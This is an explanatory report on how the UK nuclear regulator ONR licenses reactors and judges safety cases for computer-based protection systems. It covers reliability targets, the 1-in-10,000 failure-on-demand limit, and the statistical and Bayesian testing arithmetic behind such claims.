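# How the UK nuclear regulator accepts safety software under demanding reliability requirements

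## How is a nuclear reactor licensed in the UK, and what does its protection system do?

A nuclear reactor's protection system detects dangerous conditions, shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. Older plants did this with relays and fixed electronic circuits. Modern plants do much of it with computers, so public safety depends partly on whether software will work correctly in an emergency that may never happen. In Great Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the statutory nuclear safety regulator since 2014, judges whether an operator has made a good enough case for relying on that software. Its inspectors work under laws that cover nuclear sites as a whole, and use a few ideas from reliability engineering that also apply outside the nuclear industry.

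### The licence and its conditions

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor on a site in Great Britain without a nuclear site licence from ONR. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the licence goes to a named company for a defined site. It lasts indefinitely, but the company cannot transfer it. The company that holds the licence, called the licensee, is legally responsible for safety on the site.

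*The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), which the energy department, DESNZ, published under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety, lists three licensees for the power stations it covers. One of them, EDF Energy Nuclear Generation, was running eight gas-cooled reactors of British design and one pressurised water reactor, Sizewell B, in May 2025. The other two companies hold the licences for Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C, each a pair of large pressurised water reactors of a French design, the EPR.

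Even with a licence, a company needs ONR's permission to pass certain stages in building and starting up a plant, which ONR sets and calls hold points. Typical hold points are pouring the first structural concrete, bringing nuclear fuel to the site and first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. At each one, the licensee submits a safety case for the next step, and ONR gives permission if its inspectors find the case adequate. The Sizewell C company applied for its licence in June 2020. The licence took effect almost four years later, in May 2024, and the company still needed ONR's permission for key stages of construction and commissioning.

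The 1965 Act also obliges ONR to attach whatever conditions it considers "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety". ONR has a standard set of 36 conditions, seven of which matter most for a protection system. The text of these seven is in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017).

| Condition | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|
| 14, Safety documentation | Make arrangements to produce and assess safety cases for every phase from design to decommissioning |
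| 15, Periodic review | Review and reassess those safety cases systematically |
| 20, Modification to design of plant under construction | Control design changes that may affect safety, and grade them by their safety significance |
| 22, Modification or experiment on existing plant | Apply the same control to changes on existing plant |
| 23, Operating rules | Produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, identify the limits it depends on, and keep within them |
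| 27, Safety mechanisms, devices and circuits | Operate, inspect, maintain or test a plant only with "suitable and sufficient" safety mechanisms connected and in good working order |
| 28, Examination, inspection, maintenance and testing | Examine and test all plant that may affect safety, to a written schedule |

These seven conditions apply to software, even though the word does not appear in their text. For example, "modification" means any alteration to plant, processes or safety cases, so a new version of a protection program falls under Condition 20 while the plant is being built and under Condition 22 once the plant exists. In either case, ONR can require the licensee to obtain its consent before moving from one stage of the change to the next.

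### Goals instead of rules

British nuclear law is mostly goal-setting, and Parliament and the regulator deliberately chose broad terms like "adequate" and "suitable and sufficient". ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* contrasts goal-setting duties with prescriptive ones, which fix a definite objective, such as a numerical dose limit, or the means of reaching it. A goal-setting duty names the outcome, usually with some test of reasonableness, and leaves the choice of means to the company. So no British statute specifies which programming language a protection system must use or how many tests it must pass. The licensee proposes an approach and must justify it. This lets a company bring in new technology without waiting for Parliament to amend a rule, but the company also has no checklist for judging when it has done enough.

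The most important of these goals comes from general workplace law. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, every employer must protect its workers and anyone else its activities might harm "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and regulators usually describe this duty as reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and ONR treats the two phrases as interchangeable when it assesses a case. Their meaning comes from a 1949 mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer weighs the money, time or trouble a further safety measure would take against the risk it would remove. The employer may decline the measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so it must go ahead even when the sacrifice seems somewhat greater than the benefit.

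In essence, ONR asks what more could be done to reduce the risk and why the licensee should not do it. For a protection system, it might ask why the licensee should not commission another round of testing or have a second team analyse the code. Meeting a numerical reliability target is not enough by itself, and ONR does not consider whether a particular company can afford a measure. The argument is mainly qualitative, although a cost-benefit calculation can support it.

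In familiar situations, licensees and ONR avoid arguing every detail from first principles by relying on "relevant good practice", meaning the measures that usually satisfy the ALARP duty in similar circumstances. These usually come from published standards and ONR's own guidance. The measures have to be good enough, but the law does not demand the best available anywhere. Relevant good practice has no legal force of its own, and a licensee may do something different if the risk is still as low as reasonably practicable. A court has the final word in a dispute. For novel technology, good practice is only a starting point and the licensee must supply a fuller argument, which is one reason software has given the industry so much work.

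### The safety case, and who judges it

The licensee makes its argument in a safety case. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify safety at each stage of an installation's life. The safety case should lead the reader from claims through arguments to evidence. For example, the licensee might claim that the protection system will shut the reactor down if coolant pressure falls too low. The argument would give the reasons to believe this, and the evidence would include design documents, analyses of the program and test records.

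The licensee owns the safety case. A specialist manufacturer may well have written the software and produced most of the evidence, but the licensee cannot delegate its responsibility for safety to a supplier. It has to understand the evidence well enough to vouch for it. It also has to run the plant as the case assumes because, according to the same draft, producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe.

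ONR examines the safety case and decides whether it is adequate. If it grants permission, it allows a particular licensee to take a particular step. Its inspectors do not design the protection system or certify it as a product that any operator could install. The safety case must demonstrate the integrity of every safety system, but *Safety systems* (2024), an ONR guide for inspectors, states that ONR will normally assess only a sample of that information. Inspectors choose the sample according to the size of the hazard, and they also consider novelty, uncertainty and what they know of the licensee's performance.

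Because ONR checks only a sample, it can miss a flaw in a part it did not examine. A regulator with limited staff could hardly work otherwise, but ONR's acceptance is only as reliable as the checking that the licensee and others have already done. Inspectors following the guide therefore also look for evidence that every safety system has been independently assessed, with more rigour and more independence where more depends on the system.

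ONR can enforce its judgements. Under the licence conditions, it can withhold consent for an activity or direct a licensee to shut down an operation. Its inspectors can also serve notices that require improvements or stop dangerous work, and in England and Wales they can prosecute.

To keep these judgements consistent, inspectors use the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) and, beneath them, technical assessment guides (TAGs) on individual subjects. TAG 046 covers computer-based safety systems. ONR describes the SAPs as guidance to inspectors in most cases, mandatory only where they refer to legal requirements, and warns that they are not sufficient to serve as design standards. The current edition dates from 2014, with minor revisions in 2020. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a barristers' commentary, gave December 2026 as the expected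 date for the final text of the replacement. The replacement coincides with a wider reform of nuclear regulation.

Although the SAPs are guidance, ONR counts them as relevant good practice, and it acknowledges that a court would probably find ONR's view of good practice persuasive. A licensee that departs from the SAPs should expect to have to show that its alternative is equally safe.

### One demand, from sensor to control rod

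A protection system plays no part in generating electricity. ONR compares a safety system to the net beneath a tightrope walker, which can be removed without affecting the walk. The system may go years without a demand, the engineers' word for an occasion on which it has to act. A fault inside it can therefore stay hidden until someone tests the system or a real demand occurs.

Suppose a pipe in a pressurised water reactor leaks and the pressure of the cooling water starts to drop. Four separate sensors measure that pressure. ONR expects a sensor to measure the relevant quantity as directly as possible. For example, it accepts an instrument that detects a loss of flow by measuring the pressure difference across a plate in the pipe. It would want a specific justification for inferring flow from pump speed, because a pump can spin without moving as much water as it should.

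Each sensor feeds its own channel, a chain of equipment that ideally shares nothing with the other three. The channel's computer converts the sensor's signal into a number and compares it with a preset limit. If the pressure is below the limit, the channel signals for a shutdown, or "trip". The channels then combine their results. One US patent, *Fault-tolerant reactor protection system*, describes a layout in which each of four microprocessor units sends its sensor reading to the other three along optical fibres, and the system votes at two levels on whether to trip. Under the common two-out-of-four rule, the reactor trips as soon as any two channels signal for it.

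The vote opens circuit breakers, which cut the current to the mechanisms that hold the control rods above the reactor core. The rods, which absorb neutrons, then fall into the core under gravity, and the chain reaction dies away within seconds. A power cut to the mechanisms would also drop the rods, so the arrangement is fail-safe in that respect. Even if the leak stops or the pressure recovers, the trip should stay in force until staff reset it by hand.

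After shutdown, the fuel continues to produce heat from radioactive decay, so the protection system also has to start equipment that removes this heat. In its safety documentation for the EPR, EDF Energy lists three main functions to which the protection system contributes: controlling the fuel's reactivity, removing its heat, and confining radioactive material.

### What four channels can and cannot do

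Engineers measure the reliability of such a system by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails to act when called on. A pfd of 1 in 1,000, also written as 0.001 or 10⁻³, means one failure in every 1,000 demands on average. If demands came once a year, the system would fail about once every thousand years.

Using several channels to do one job is called redundancy, and it can greatly reduce the pfd. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to respond to a demand, and the channels fail independently. A system with two-out-of-four voting fails to respond only if at least three channels fail. There are four ways to pick three channels out of four, so the pfd is roughly 4 × 0.01³, or 4 in a million. If staff take one channel out of service for repair, two-out-of-three voting among the others still gives a pfd of about 3 in 10,000.

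Tripping on a signal from any single channel would be more reliable still on a real demand, but one broken sensor could then shut down a healthy power station. A needless trip costs money, and ONR warns that a safety system can create hazards by operating at the wrong time. If each channel also has a 1 in 100 chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, tripping on any one channel would cause a needless shutdown in about 4% of months, against roughly 0.06% under the two-out-of-four rule. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a common alternative that splits four sensors into two pairs and trips when at least one sensor in each pair signals a trip. This too tolerates a single false alarm and lets staff test sensors while the reactor runs, but two failures in the same pair prevent a trip. If each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on demand,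 the pfd of this arrangement is about 2 in 10,000, some fifty times worse than two-out-of-four.

This arithmetic assumes that the channels fail independently. That assumption suits random hardware failure, in which a component wears out or breaks unpredictably. Two components seldom break in the same hour by coincidence, but they may break together if they share a cause, such as a fire, a flood or a bad batch of parts. Engineers call this common cause failure. Even if only one in a hundred of a channel's failures came from something that disabled all four channels at once, those failures alone would contribute a pfd of 1 in 10,000, which is 25 times the figure for independent failures.

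Software is the extreme case because it does not wear out and fails only through mistakes in writing the program or specifying what it should do. ONR calls specification errors common and easily overlooked. Such a mistake is a systematic fault, which causes a failure in every copy of the program whenever certain conditions arise. Suppose the program mishandles a sudden fall in pressure that comes straight after a slow rise. It works correctly on almost every demand, but when this one occurs, all four computers receive much the same readings, run the same instructions and reach the same wrong answer, so none votes to trip the reactor. A fifth identical channel would fail in the same way. Replacing a computer cures a hardware failure, but here the new computer would run the same faulty program.

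A program behaves the same way every time it receives the same inputs, but nobody knows exactly which sequence of temperatures and pressures the next emergency will bring. The pfd of a faulty program is therefore the chance that the next demand is one it mishandles. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the pfd of the whole four-channel system can be no better than 1 in 1,000, however good the hardware. Only something dissimilar, such as a second system built on different principles, can protect against the fault. ONR advises against relying on software alone where the plant needs a pfd below 1 in 10,000.

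Engineers cannot observe the pfd directly, so they have to estimate it from evidence and state a confidence level for the estimate, which is easy to confuse with the pfd itself. Suppose a system succeeds on all of 299 realistic test demands chosen at random. If its true pfd were 1 in 100, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%. For any worse system the chance would be smaller. Statisticians then say that the test supports a pfd of 1 in 100 or better at a confidence level of 95%.

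The pfd describes the system, while the confidence level describes how unlikely a system with a worse pfd would have been to pass the test. With the same evidence, a higher confidence level means a weaker claim about the pfd. At 99% confidence, those 299 successes support a pfd of only about 1 in 65, and a pfd of 1 in 100 would require 459 successes. A 95% confidence level does not mean a 95% probability that the system is good enough. To calculate that probability, an assessor would also need to state how likely the system was to be good enough before testing began.

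## How is the required reliability set, and why does the regulator stop at one failure in 10,000 demands?

The pfd that a protection system must achieve comes from a division. Engineers choose a harm, such as a large radiation dose to someone living near the plant, and decide how often it could tolerably happen. They then estimate how often the fault that could cause it will occur, and divide one frequency by the other:

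required pfd = tolerable frequency of the harm ÷ frequency of the initiating fault

If the harm is tolerable once in a million years and the fault that could cause it happens once in a hundred years, the protection must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The required reliability is lower if the fault is rarer and higher if the harm is worse.

### How often is tolerable?

ONR takes its idea of a tolerable frequency from *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, published in 1992. HSE divided risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. For a member of the public, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of death per year is 1 in 10,000 or more, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million.

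In the SAPs, the upper boundary is the basic safety level (BSL), which ONR expects every installation to meet. An old plant whose risk exceeds the BSL may continue to run only if the licensee shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. ONR will then want a plan for reducing the risk as soon as possible. Between the two boundaries, the licensee must still reduce the risk to as low as is reasonably practicable.

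The division needs a frequency for an accident of a particular severity, so the SAPs also set levels by radiation dose, measured in millisieverts (mSv). These are the levels for accidents that affect people outside the site:

| Dose to a person off the site | Basic safety level, per year | Lower level, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 mSv | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 to 10 mSv | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
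| 10 to 100 mSv | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Over 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Each figure is the total for all possible accidents at one facility. A separate measure covers all accidents across a whole site that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. Its upper level is 1 in 100,000 per year, and its lower level is 1 in 10 million per year.

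The SAPs in force call these figures numerical targets and the lower level the Basic Safety Objective. In the consultation opened in July 2026, ONR (2026) proposed calling the figures "risk indicators" and renaming the lower level the Regulatory Focus Level. The new name reflects the level's purpose for inspectors, who should not press for further improvements if a credible estimate puts the risk below it. ONR adds that the level is not a target for licensees, who may choose their own measures of risk.

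The revision also changes some dose levels. For example, the lower level for a person off the site rises from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv per year in normal operation, and from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv for the faults that a plant's designers must plan for. The accident frequencies in the table do not change, so the pfd calculation stays the same.

ONR (2025) planned to publish the new edition in summer 2026, but the final text had not appeared by early December, so the existing edition still applied. The risk levels may change again, because ONR intends to update them once a government expert panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk reports.

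### A worked example

The figures in this example do not describe a real plant. A reactor loses its normal supply of feedwater, which carries away its heat, about once every ten years, or 0.1 times per year. If the protection system then fails to act, assume that the core melts and somebody outside the site receives more than 1,000 mSv.

The lower level for such an accident is 1 in a million per year. That has to cover every fault at the facility, so the designer allots a tenth of it, or 10⁻⁷ per year, to the loss of feedwater. The required pfd is then:

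10⁻⁷ per year ÷ 0.1 per year = 10⁻⁶

The protection may fail on at most one demand in a million. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the current issue of TAG 046, gives 1 in 10,000 as the best claim for a single computer system, which is 100 times more failures than allowed. If the designer aimed only for the basic safety level, the same division would give 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. A single computer system could meet that target, but with no margin before the unacceptable region.

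The designer could make the loss of feedwater rarer, or add equipment that limits the dose when the protection fails. The designer could also add a second protection system of a different kind. A computer system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and a hardwired one with a pfd of 1 in 100 would together have a pfd of 1 in a million if their failures were independent. Sizewell B's designers divided a requirement of 1 in 10 million between two systems.

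### Categories, classes and the claims they allow

The calculation also helps determine how much work the software needs. Engineers first give each safety function, such as shutting the reactor down when coolant pressure falls, a category from A to C. The category depends on how often the initiating fault occurs and how serious the radiological consequences would be. They then give the equipment that performs the function a safety class from 1 to 3. ONR starts by assuming that a class 1 system performs a category A function, a class 2 system a category B function, and a class 3 system a category C function.

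ONR borrows from IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems, to connect the class with a number. The standard recommends software development techniques for each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the techniques become more demanding at higher levels. The table in TAG 046 sets out what ONR expects at each class, though ONR calls the table indicative.

| Function and system | Range of pfd | Techniques expected initially | Claim accepted initially | Best claim allowed |
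|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A, class 1 | Below 1 in 1,000, down to 1 in 100,000 | SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Category B, class 2 | Below 1 in 100, down to 1 in 1,000 | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Category C, class 3 | Below 1 in 10, down to 1 in 100 | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

The same numbers apply to systems that work continuously, such as control systems, but as dangerous failures per year instead of failures per demand.

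ONR gives less credit for these techniques than a licensee might expect from the industrial standard, IEC 61508. In that standard, SIL 2 covers pfds from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 1,000. A licensee that applies SIL 2 techniques to a class 2 system can initially claim only 1 in 100, the weakest figure in that band. To claim 1 in 1,000, it must show by calculation that the hardware is good enough and present an especially strong case for the software. Similarly, SIL 4 covers 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 100,000, but ONR allows software to claim only 1 in 10,000, so a computer system cannot claim the more reliable part of the class 1 range. SIL 3 does not appear in the table, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 always requires a SIL 4 system.

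These figures are coarse because nobody calculates the software part. Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from records of similar components. For software, ONR wants the argument to rest mainly on deterministic methods, which means showing that the design, the code and the development process meet set expectations, without attaching a probability to each. The software figure is then a judgement about how strong the whole case is. Inspectors told the ATLAS Consortium, which studied the subject for ONR in 2022, that they would be likely to question any software figure more precise than a power of ten. They also said that if the hardware and the software each have a pfd of 1 in 1,000, they treat the whole system as 1 in 1,000. Adding the two would give 2 in 1,000, but the software figure is too uncertain for the difference to matter.

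### Small claims, and why they cannot pile up

At the other end of the scale, ONR lets a licensee claim a pfd no better than about 3 × 10⁻¹, or three failures in every ten demands, for a computer without justifying its software. For any better claim, the licensee must make the full two-part case, showing that the system was well made and that independent people have checked it, though the amount of work depends on the system's class. The threshold also applies to chips whose circuits engineers configure with a programming-like language, because these are about as complex as software and can contain the same kinds of mistake.

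ONR set the threshold at 0.3 so that claims of a pfd of about 1 in 10, where IEC 61508 begins, would fall clearly inside its requirements. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), an earlier issue of TAG 046, gave the threshold as "of the order of" 1 in 10 and noted that inspectors should read this as 0.3. For control systems, the equivalent is 0.3 failures per year. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, told the ATLAS Consortium that it applies this limit to software for which it has no supporting case.

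A single claim of 0.3 makes little difference to safety, but several combined could greatly lower the reliability that the protection system is calculated to need. In the feedwater example, suppose that four ordinary computers on the plant, including a control system and an alarm, could each prevent the loss of feedwater from developing into a demand on the protection system. The licensee claims a pfd of only 0.3 for each, so none needs a software case. The four claims multiply to 0.0081, which cuts the frequency of demands from once in 10 years to about once in 1,200. The required pfd of the protection system then changes from 1 in a million to about 1 in 8,000, which a single computer system could achieve. But nobody has examined the four programs, and a shared component or a common mistake in their specifications could make them all fail together.

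ONR warned in 2008 that such combinations are often hidden in the figure for the initiating fault's frequency, where an inspector could easily overlook them. They could also lead the licensee to classify the protection system too low. ONR therefore allows a total claim of about 1 in 10 for all such systems in any one sequence of events. If a licensee wants to claim more, the inspector considers whether to treat each system as a safety system that needs its own full case.

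Other regulators apply a similar rule. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026) sets out the common position of 11 regulators and technical organisations from nine countries, including ONR. These organisations do not allow a licensee to use four systems, each with a pfd of 1 in 10, in place of one with a pfd of 1 in 10,000.

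### Where the limit of 1 in 10,000 comes from

ONR's reliability limit for a single computer system has hardly changed since at least 2008. In that year's guide, ONR called one failure in 10,000 demands "the best that can justifiably be claimed for computer based" safety systems. In the 2023 issue, ONR wrote that this "is considered to be the best" figure for "any single" system. The word "single" means the limit does not apply to a combination of dissimilar systems.

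In both issues of the guide, ONR accepted that advances in software engineering might one day justify a better figure. It required a "strong" case for this in 2008 and an "adequate" one in 2023, which is slightly less strict, but the limit stayed at one failure in 10,000 demands despite 15 years of new tools and methods.

The international position is less strict. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software unanimously requires regulators to treat any claim below 1 in 10,000 with "extreme caution", but it does not ban such claims. The requirement applies only where the computer system has a numerical reliability target. A licensee in another country could therefore argue for 1 in 50,000 without contradicting the common position, whereas a British licensee would have to persuade ONR to depart from its own guide.

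ONR supports the figure by citing other documents and does not calculate it. In 2008 it cited four:

- a safety guide on software from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), published in 2000
- HSE's *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*
- IEC 61226, an international standard for classifying nuclear control functions
- *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the 1998 report of an HSE study group.

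By 2023, a newer IAEA guide had replaced the first of these, and the 2018 edition of the regulators' common position had replaced *The Tolerability of Risk*. The other two remained, although ONR now cited a later edition of the standard.

These citations provide less independent support than their number suggests. ONR helped to write the common position, so it is partly citing itself. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software refers to a review of nuclear standards that also advise caution below 1 in 10,000. The Task Force acknowledges that nobody can precisely measure a computer system's reliability and that estimates usually come from expert judgement, informed by operating experience and good engineering practice. The agreement among these bodies shows that many specialists find the figure sensible, but it does not come from several separate measurements.

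An ONR inspector argued for this judgement at the 2022 workshop. According to the ATLAS Consortium, the inspector believed from long experience that systems built to a given SIL typically achieve the matching reliability because they are built rigorously. The inspector added that nobody can know a particular system's reliability until it is operating. A protection system may face a demand only once in ten years, so even operation provides little evidence of its reliability.

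The limit is a judgement, and a different group of experts could reasonably have chosen 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 30,000. It applies to the reliability a licensee can justify, and the system's actual reliability may be much better or much worse. A program with no faults never fails, so its probability of failure on demand is zero. Another program, built by the same people using the same methods, might contain one serious mistake that affects 1 demand in 500. The limit reflects how far ONR trusts today's evidence to distinguish between these two programs.

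### Why more testing would not remove it

The limit reflects more than the cost of testing. About 46,000 realistic tests without a failure support a pfd of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, and a supplier with enough computers might well run the 460,000 needed to support 1 in 100,000. If the number of tests were the only obstacle, the limit would fall as computing became cheaper.

However, the calculation depends on assumptions, which the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software lists. The tests must reflect the conditions the system will meet in use, they must be independent of each other, and the method for judging the results must detect every failure. Running more tests cannot show that these assumptions hold. Suppose that 1 real demand in 5,000 combines falling pressure with a faulty sensor in a way the test designers did not think of, and that the program mishandles it. Its pfd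 is then at least 2 in 10,000, but the supplier could run a million tests without seeing a failure because none of them includes that combination.

A mistake in the specification can have the same effect. If engineers use the specification both to write the program and to decide what counts as a correct result, the program will do the wrong thing and still pass its tests. Errors that affect few demands hardly matter when the claimed pfd is 1 in 100, but an error that affects one demand in 50,000 makes a claim of 1 in 100,000 false.

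ONR also applies the limit whether or not anyone has run such tests. It highly recommends statistical testing but does not require it, and a licensee can reach 1 in 10,000 mainly through evidence about how the system was designed, built and checked. Among the factors that bear on the limit, ONR mentions how mature current techniques are, whether engineers can apply them to real systems, how complex and novel the system is, how far users can configure it, and how easy it is to maintain. Testing affects only some of these. For example, maintenance staff could load the wrong settings into all four channels years after the last test.

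### The risk analysts' objection

Licensees of complex plants carry out a probabilistic safety analysis (PSA), a model of the whole plant that combines the frequencies of faults with the failure probabilities of systems to estimate the overall risk. Analysts use it to compare the plant with the risk levels in the SAPs and to find where improvements would do most good. Cautious figures are not always the safest to use in a PSA. ONR wants best estimates because HSE based its boundaries of tolerable risk on what actually happened in industry.

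Most of the data in a PSA are therefore best estimates, but for software, analysts have often used the deliberately pessimistic figures from the engineering case. The ATLAS Consortium warned in RRR-112, a research report for ONR, that this can make software failures "artificially dominate" the results. The consortium, which included the German safety organisation GRS and the British consultancy Corporate Risk Associates, had reviewed 52 documents and held separate workshops for industry and ONR's inspectors.

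Suppose a protection system's hardware has a best-estimate pfd of 1 in 100,000, and the model assigns its software a pfd of 1 in 10,000. Software then accounts for about 91% of the modelled failures. Halving the hardware failures would reduce the total by less than 5%, so better hardware looks like a waste of money. If a realistic figure for the software were 1.5 in 100,000, the same improvement would cut the total by 20%. The pessimistic figure makes the plant look more dangerous than it is and could also lead the licensee to reject a worthwhile safety measure.

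Analysts usually add further caution by assuming that any software failure disables every channel that runs the same program. This assumption fits a fault that is triggered in all the channels at once. But participants in the consortium's workshops cited many real cases in which a single software-based channel failed and the others kept working. The consortium still considered the assumption the most straightforward choice in most cases, provided that the failure probability is a best estimate.

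ONR uses different reliability figures in the engineering case and the PSA. In the engineering case, which is used to judge whether the system is good enough for its job, ONR expects a figure that holds at 95% to 99% confidence, and the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies. In the PSA, the licensee may use a best estimate, which ONR usually takes to mean 50% confidence, and in particular circumstances this estimate may be lower than 1 in 10,000. Both figures can come from the same evidence. For example, the ATLAS Consortium calculated that 46,052 tests without a failure support a pfd of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, or 1.5 in 100,000 at 50%.

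This principle is sound but hard to apply to a system that has not been statistically tested, because without a series of test results there is no curve from which to read a 50% figure. Participants in the workshop with inspectors agreed that no framework yet exists for deriving that figure, and the consortium found no accepted method in any industry it examined. An analyst who replaces a cautious judgement with a best estimate may just be using a more optimistic judgement.

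Licensees have found partial solutions. EDF Energy has used years of trouble-free operation to justify better figures for some devices in its existing stations. For Hinkley Point C, analysts divide each digital system into parts, such as sensors, processing logic and the underlying platform, and give each part its own failure probability instead of using one pessimistic number for the whole system. Analysts can also run the model several times with different software figures. For instance, setting the software's failure probability to zero reveals hardware weaknesses that the software figure would otherwise hide.

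Some inspectors worried that the best estimates, being more generous, could become a "back door" for weaker systems to enter the engineering case. Licensees often use the PSA to set requirements, concluding for example that a particular line of protection needs a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Those at the workshop still agreed that a PSA would benefit from both kinds of figure. One suggestion was to use the 50% values for the main result and then repeat the calculation with the 95% values, to show how much the risk would rise if the software were only as good as the engineering case can prove.

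## What can statistical testing show about software?

In statistical testing, engineers choose thousands of simulated emergencies at random, in the proportions they expect on the real plant, and check that the protection system responds correctly to each one. They can then estimate the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) with a short calculation. In ordinary testing, they pick awkward cases, such as a reading exactly on a trip limit, because programmers often make mistakes there. This finds faults efficiently, but it cannot produce a pfd because nobody knows how often those cases will come up in service.

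### How many tests?

The reasoning behind the earlier figure of 299 tests works for any claim. A system with a pfd of p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of handling n independent demands without a failure. To claim a pfd of p or better at confidence level C, engineers need enough tests to bring that chance down to 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

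Showing a pfd of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence requires 46,050 tests. This is ln 0.01 (−4.60517) divided by ln 0.9999 (−0.000100005), rounded up.

| Claimed pfd | Tests at 50% confidence | Tests at 95% | Tests at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

A claim ten times stronger takes ten times as many tests, but moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more. For a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, ONR's rounded figures in TAG 046 are 46,000 tests at 99% confidence and 7,000 at 50%. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software gives the 99% figure as about 50,000. If each test simulates a ten-minute emergency, 46,050 tests would occupy one test rig for 320 days, or ten rigs for about a month.

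These numbers assume that the system never fails during testing. A system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 has about a 5.6% chance of failing no more than once in 46,050 tests, calculated as (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. A single failure in those tests therefore lowers confidence in the claim from 99% to 94.4%. At 99% confidence, the same results support a pfd of only 1.44 in 10,000. A test plan that allowed for one failure from the start would need about 66,400 tests to support 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence.

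A safety case can seldom accept the failure in this way. ONR expects the maker to correct any failure found in dynamic testing (running the actual system) and then retest the revised version. If the program fails on test 40,000, the repaired version is a new program with no test record of its own.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

A Bayesian calculation, unlike a classical confidence level, takes account of how good the system was likely to be before testing. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible pfd, and updates it with the test results.

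The simplest prior is uniform, treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* gives the probability that the pfd is below p after N runs without a failure as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁺¹. This is the classical formula with one extra test, so the result hardly changes, but the assessor may now interpret it as the probability that the system is good enough. For example, 46,049 failure-free runs give a 99% probability that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000.

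A uniform prior implies an even chance that a reactor protection system fails on more than half of all demands, and only a 1 in 10,000 chance that it meets the target. Nobody who had watched a competent team build the system would believe this. But any other prior must be justified too, and no assessor has evidence detailed enough to support a probability for every possible pfd.

Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this problem. The assessor states only the few beliefs the evidence supports. The method then searches all the priors consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

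Suppose an assessor has studied how a team built and checked a program, and is 70% sure that it contains no faults, which would make its pfd zero. The assessor commits to nothing about the other 30%. The worst place to put that 30% is just above 1 in 10,000. A program there misses the target, and it is the hardest kind of bad program to catch, because any program with a higher pfd would probably fail sooner. After n successes, the probability that the program meets the target is therefore at least:

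0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9999ⁿ)

This reaches 99% after about 37,500 tests. Being 70% sure that the program is perfect reduces the testing by less than a fifth, and being 90% sure would still leave about 24,000 tests.

A single failure proves that the program has a fault, and this assessor said nothing about how unreliable a faulty program might be. In the worst case, all the remaining probability then lies above the target, and no number of later successes can bring it down. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes the same effect for a related measure, the chance that the program will handle a given number of future demands. To avoid this effect, the assessor must also have evidence that the program is very reliable even if it is not perfect.

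Salako and Muhammad also calculated how many more failure-free tests the extra caution requires, using the example of justifying a 99% probability of handling the next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, it takes 4,602 tests. They then supposed that the assessor could vouch for only two points of that prior (a one-in-a-million chance that the pfd is no worse than 1 in a million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is no worse than 1 in 10,000). The number of tests rose to 46,861. In this case, the worst prior puts nearly all the probability on a pfd of about 1 in 4,200, which is high enough to threaten the next 46 demands but low enough that the software could pass thousands of tests.

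The same calculation can include a failure and a repair. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that keeping the failure on the record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count after the repair. Under this approach, one failure raises the total from 4,602 to 9,229 tests with the uniform prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 with the conservative prior.

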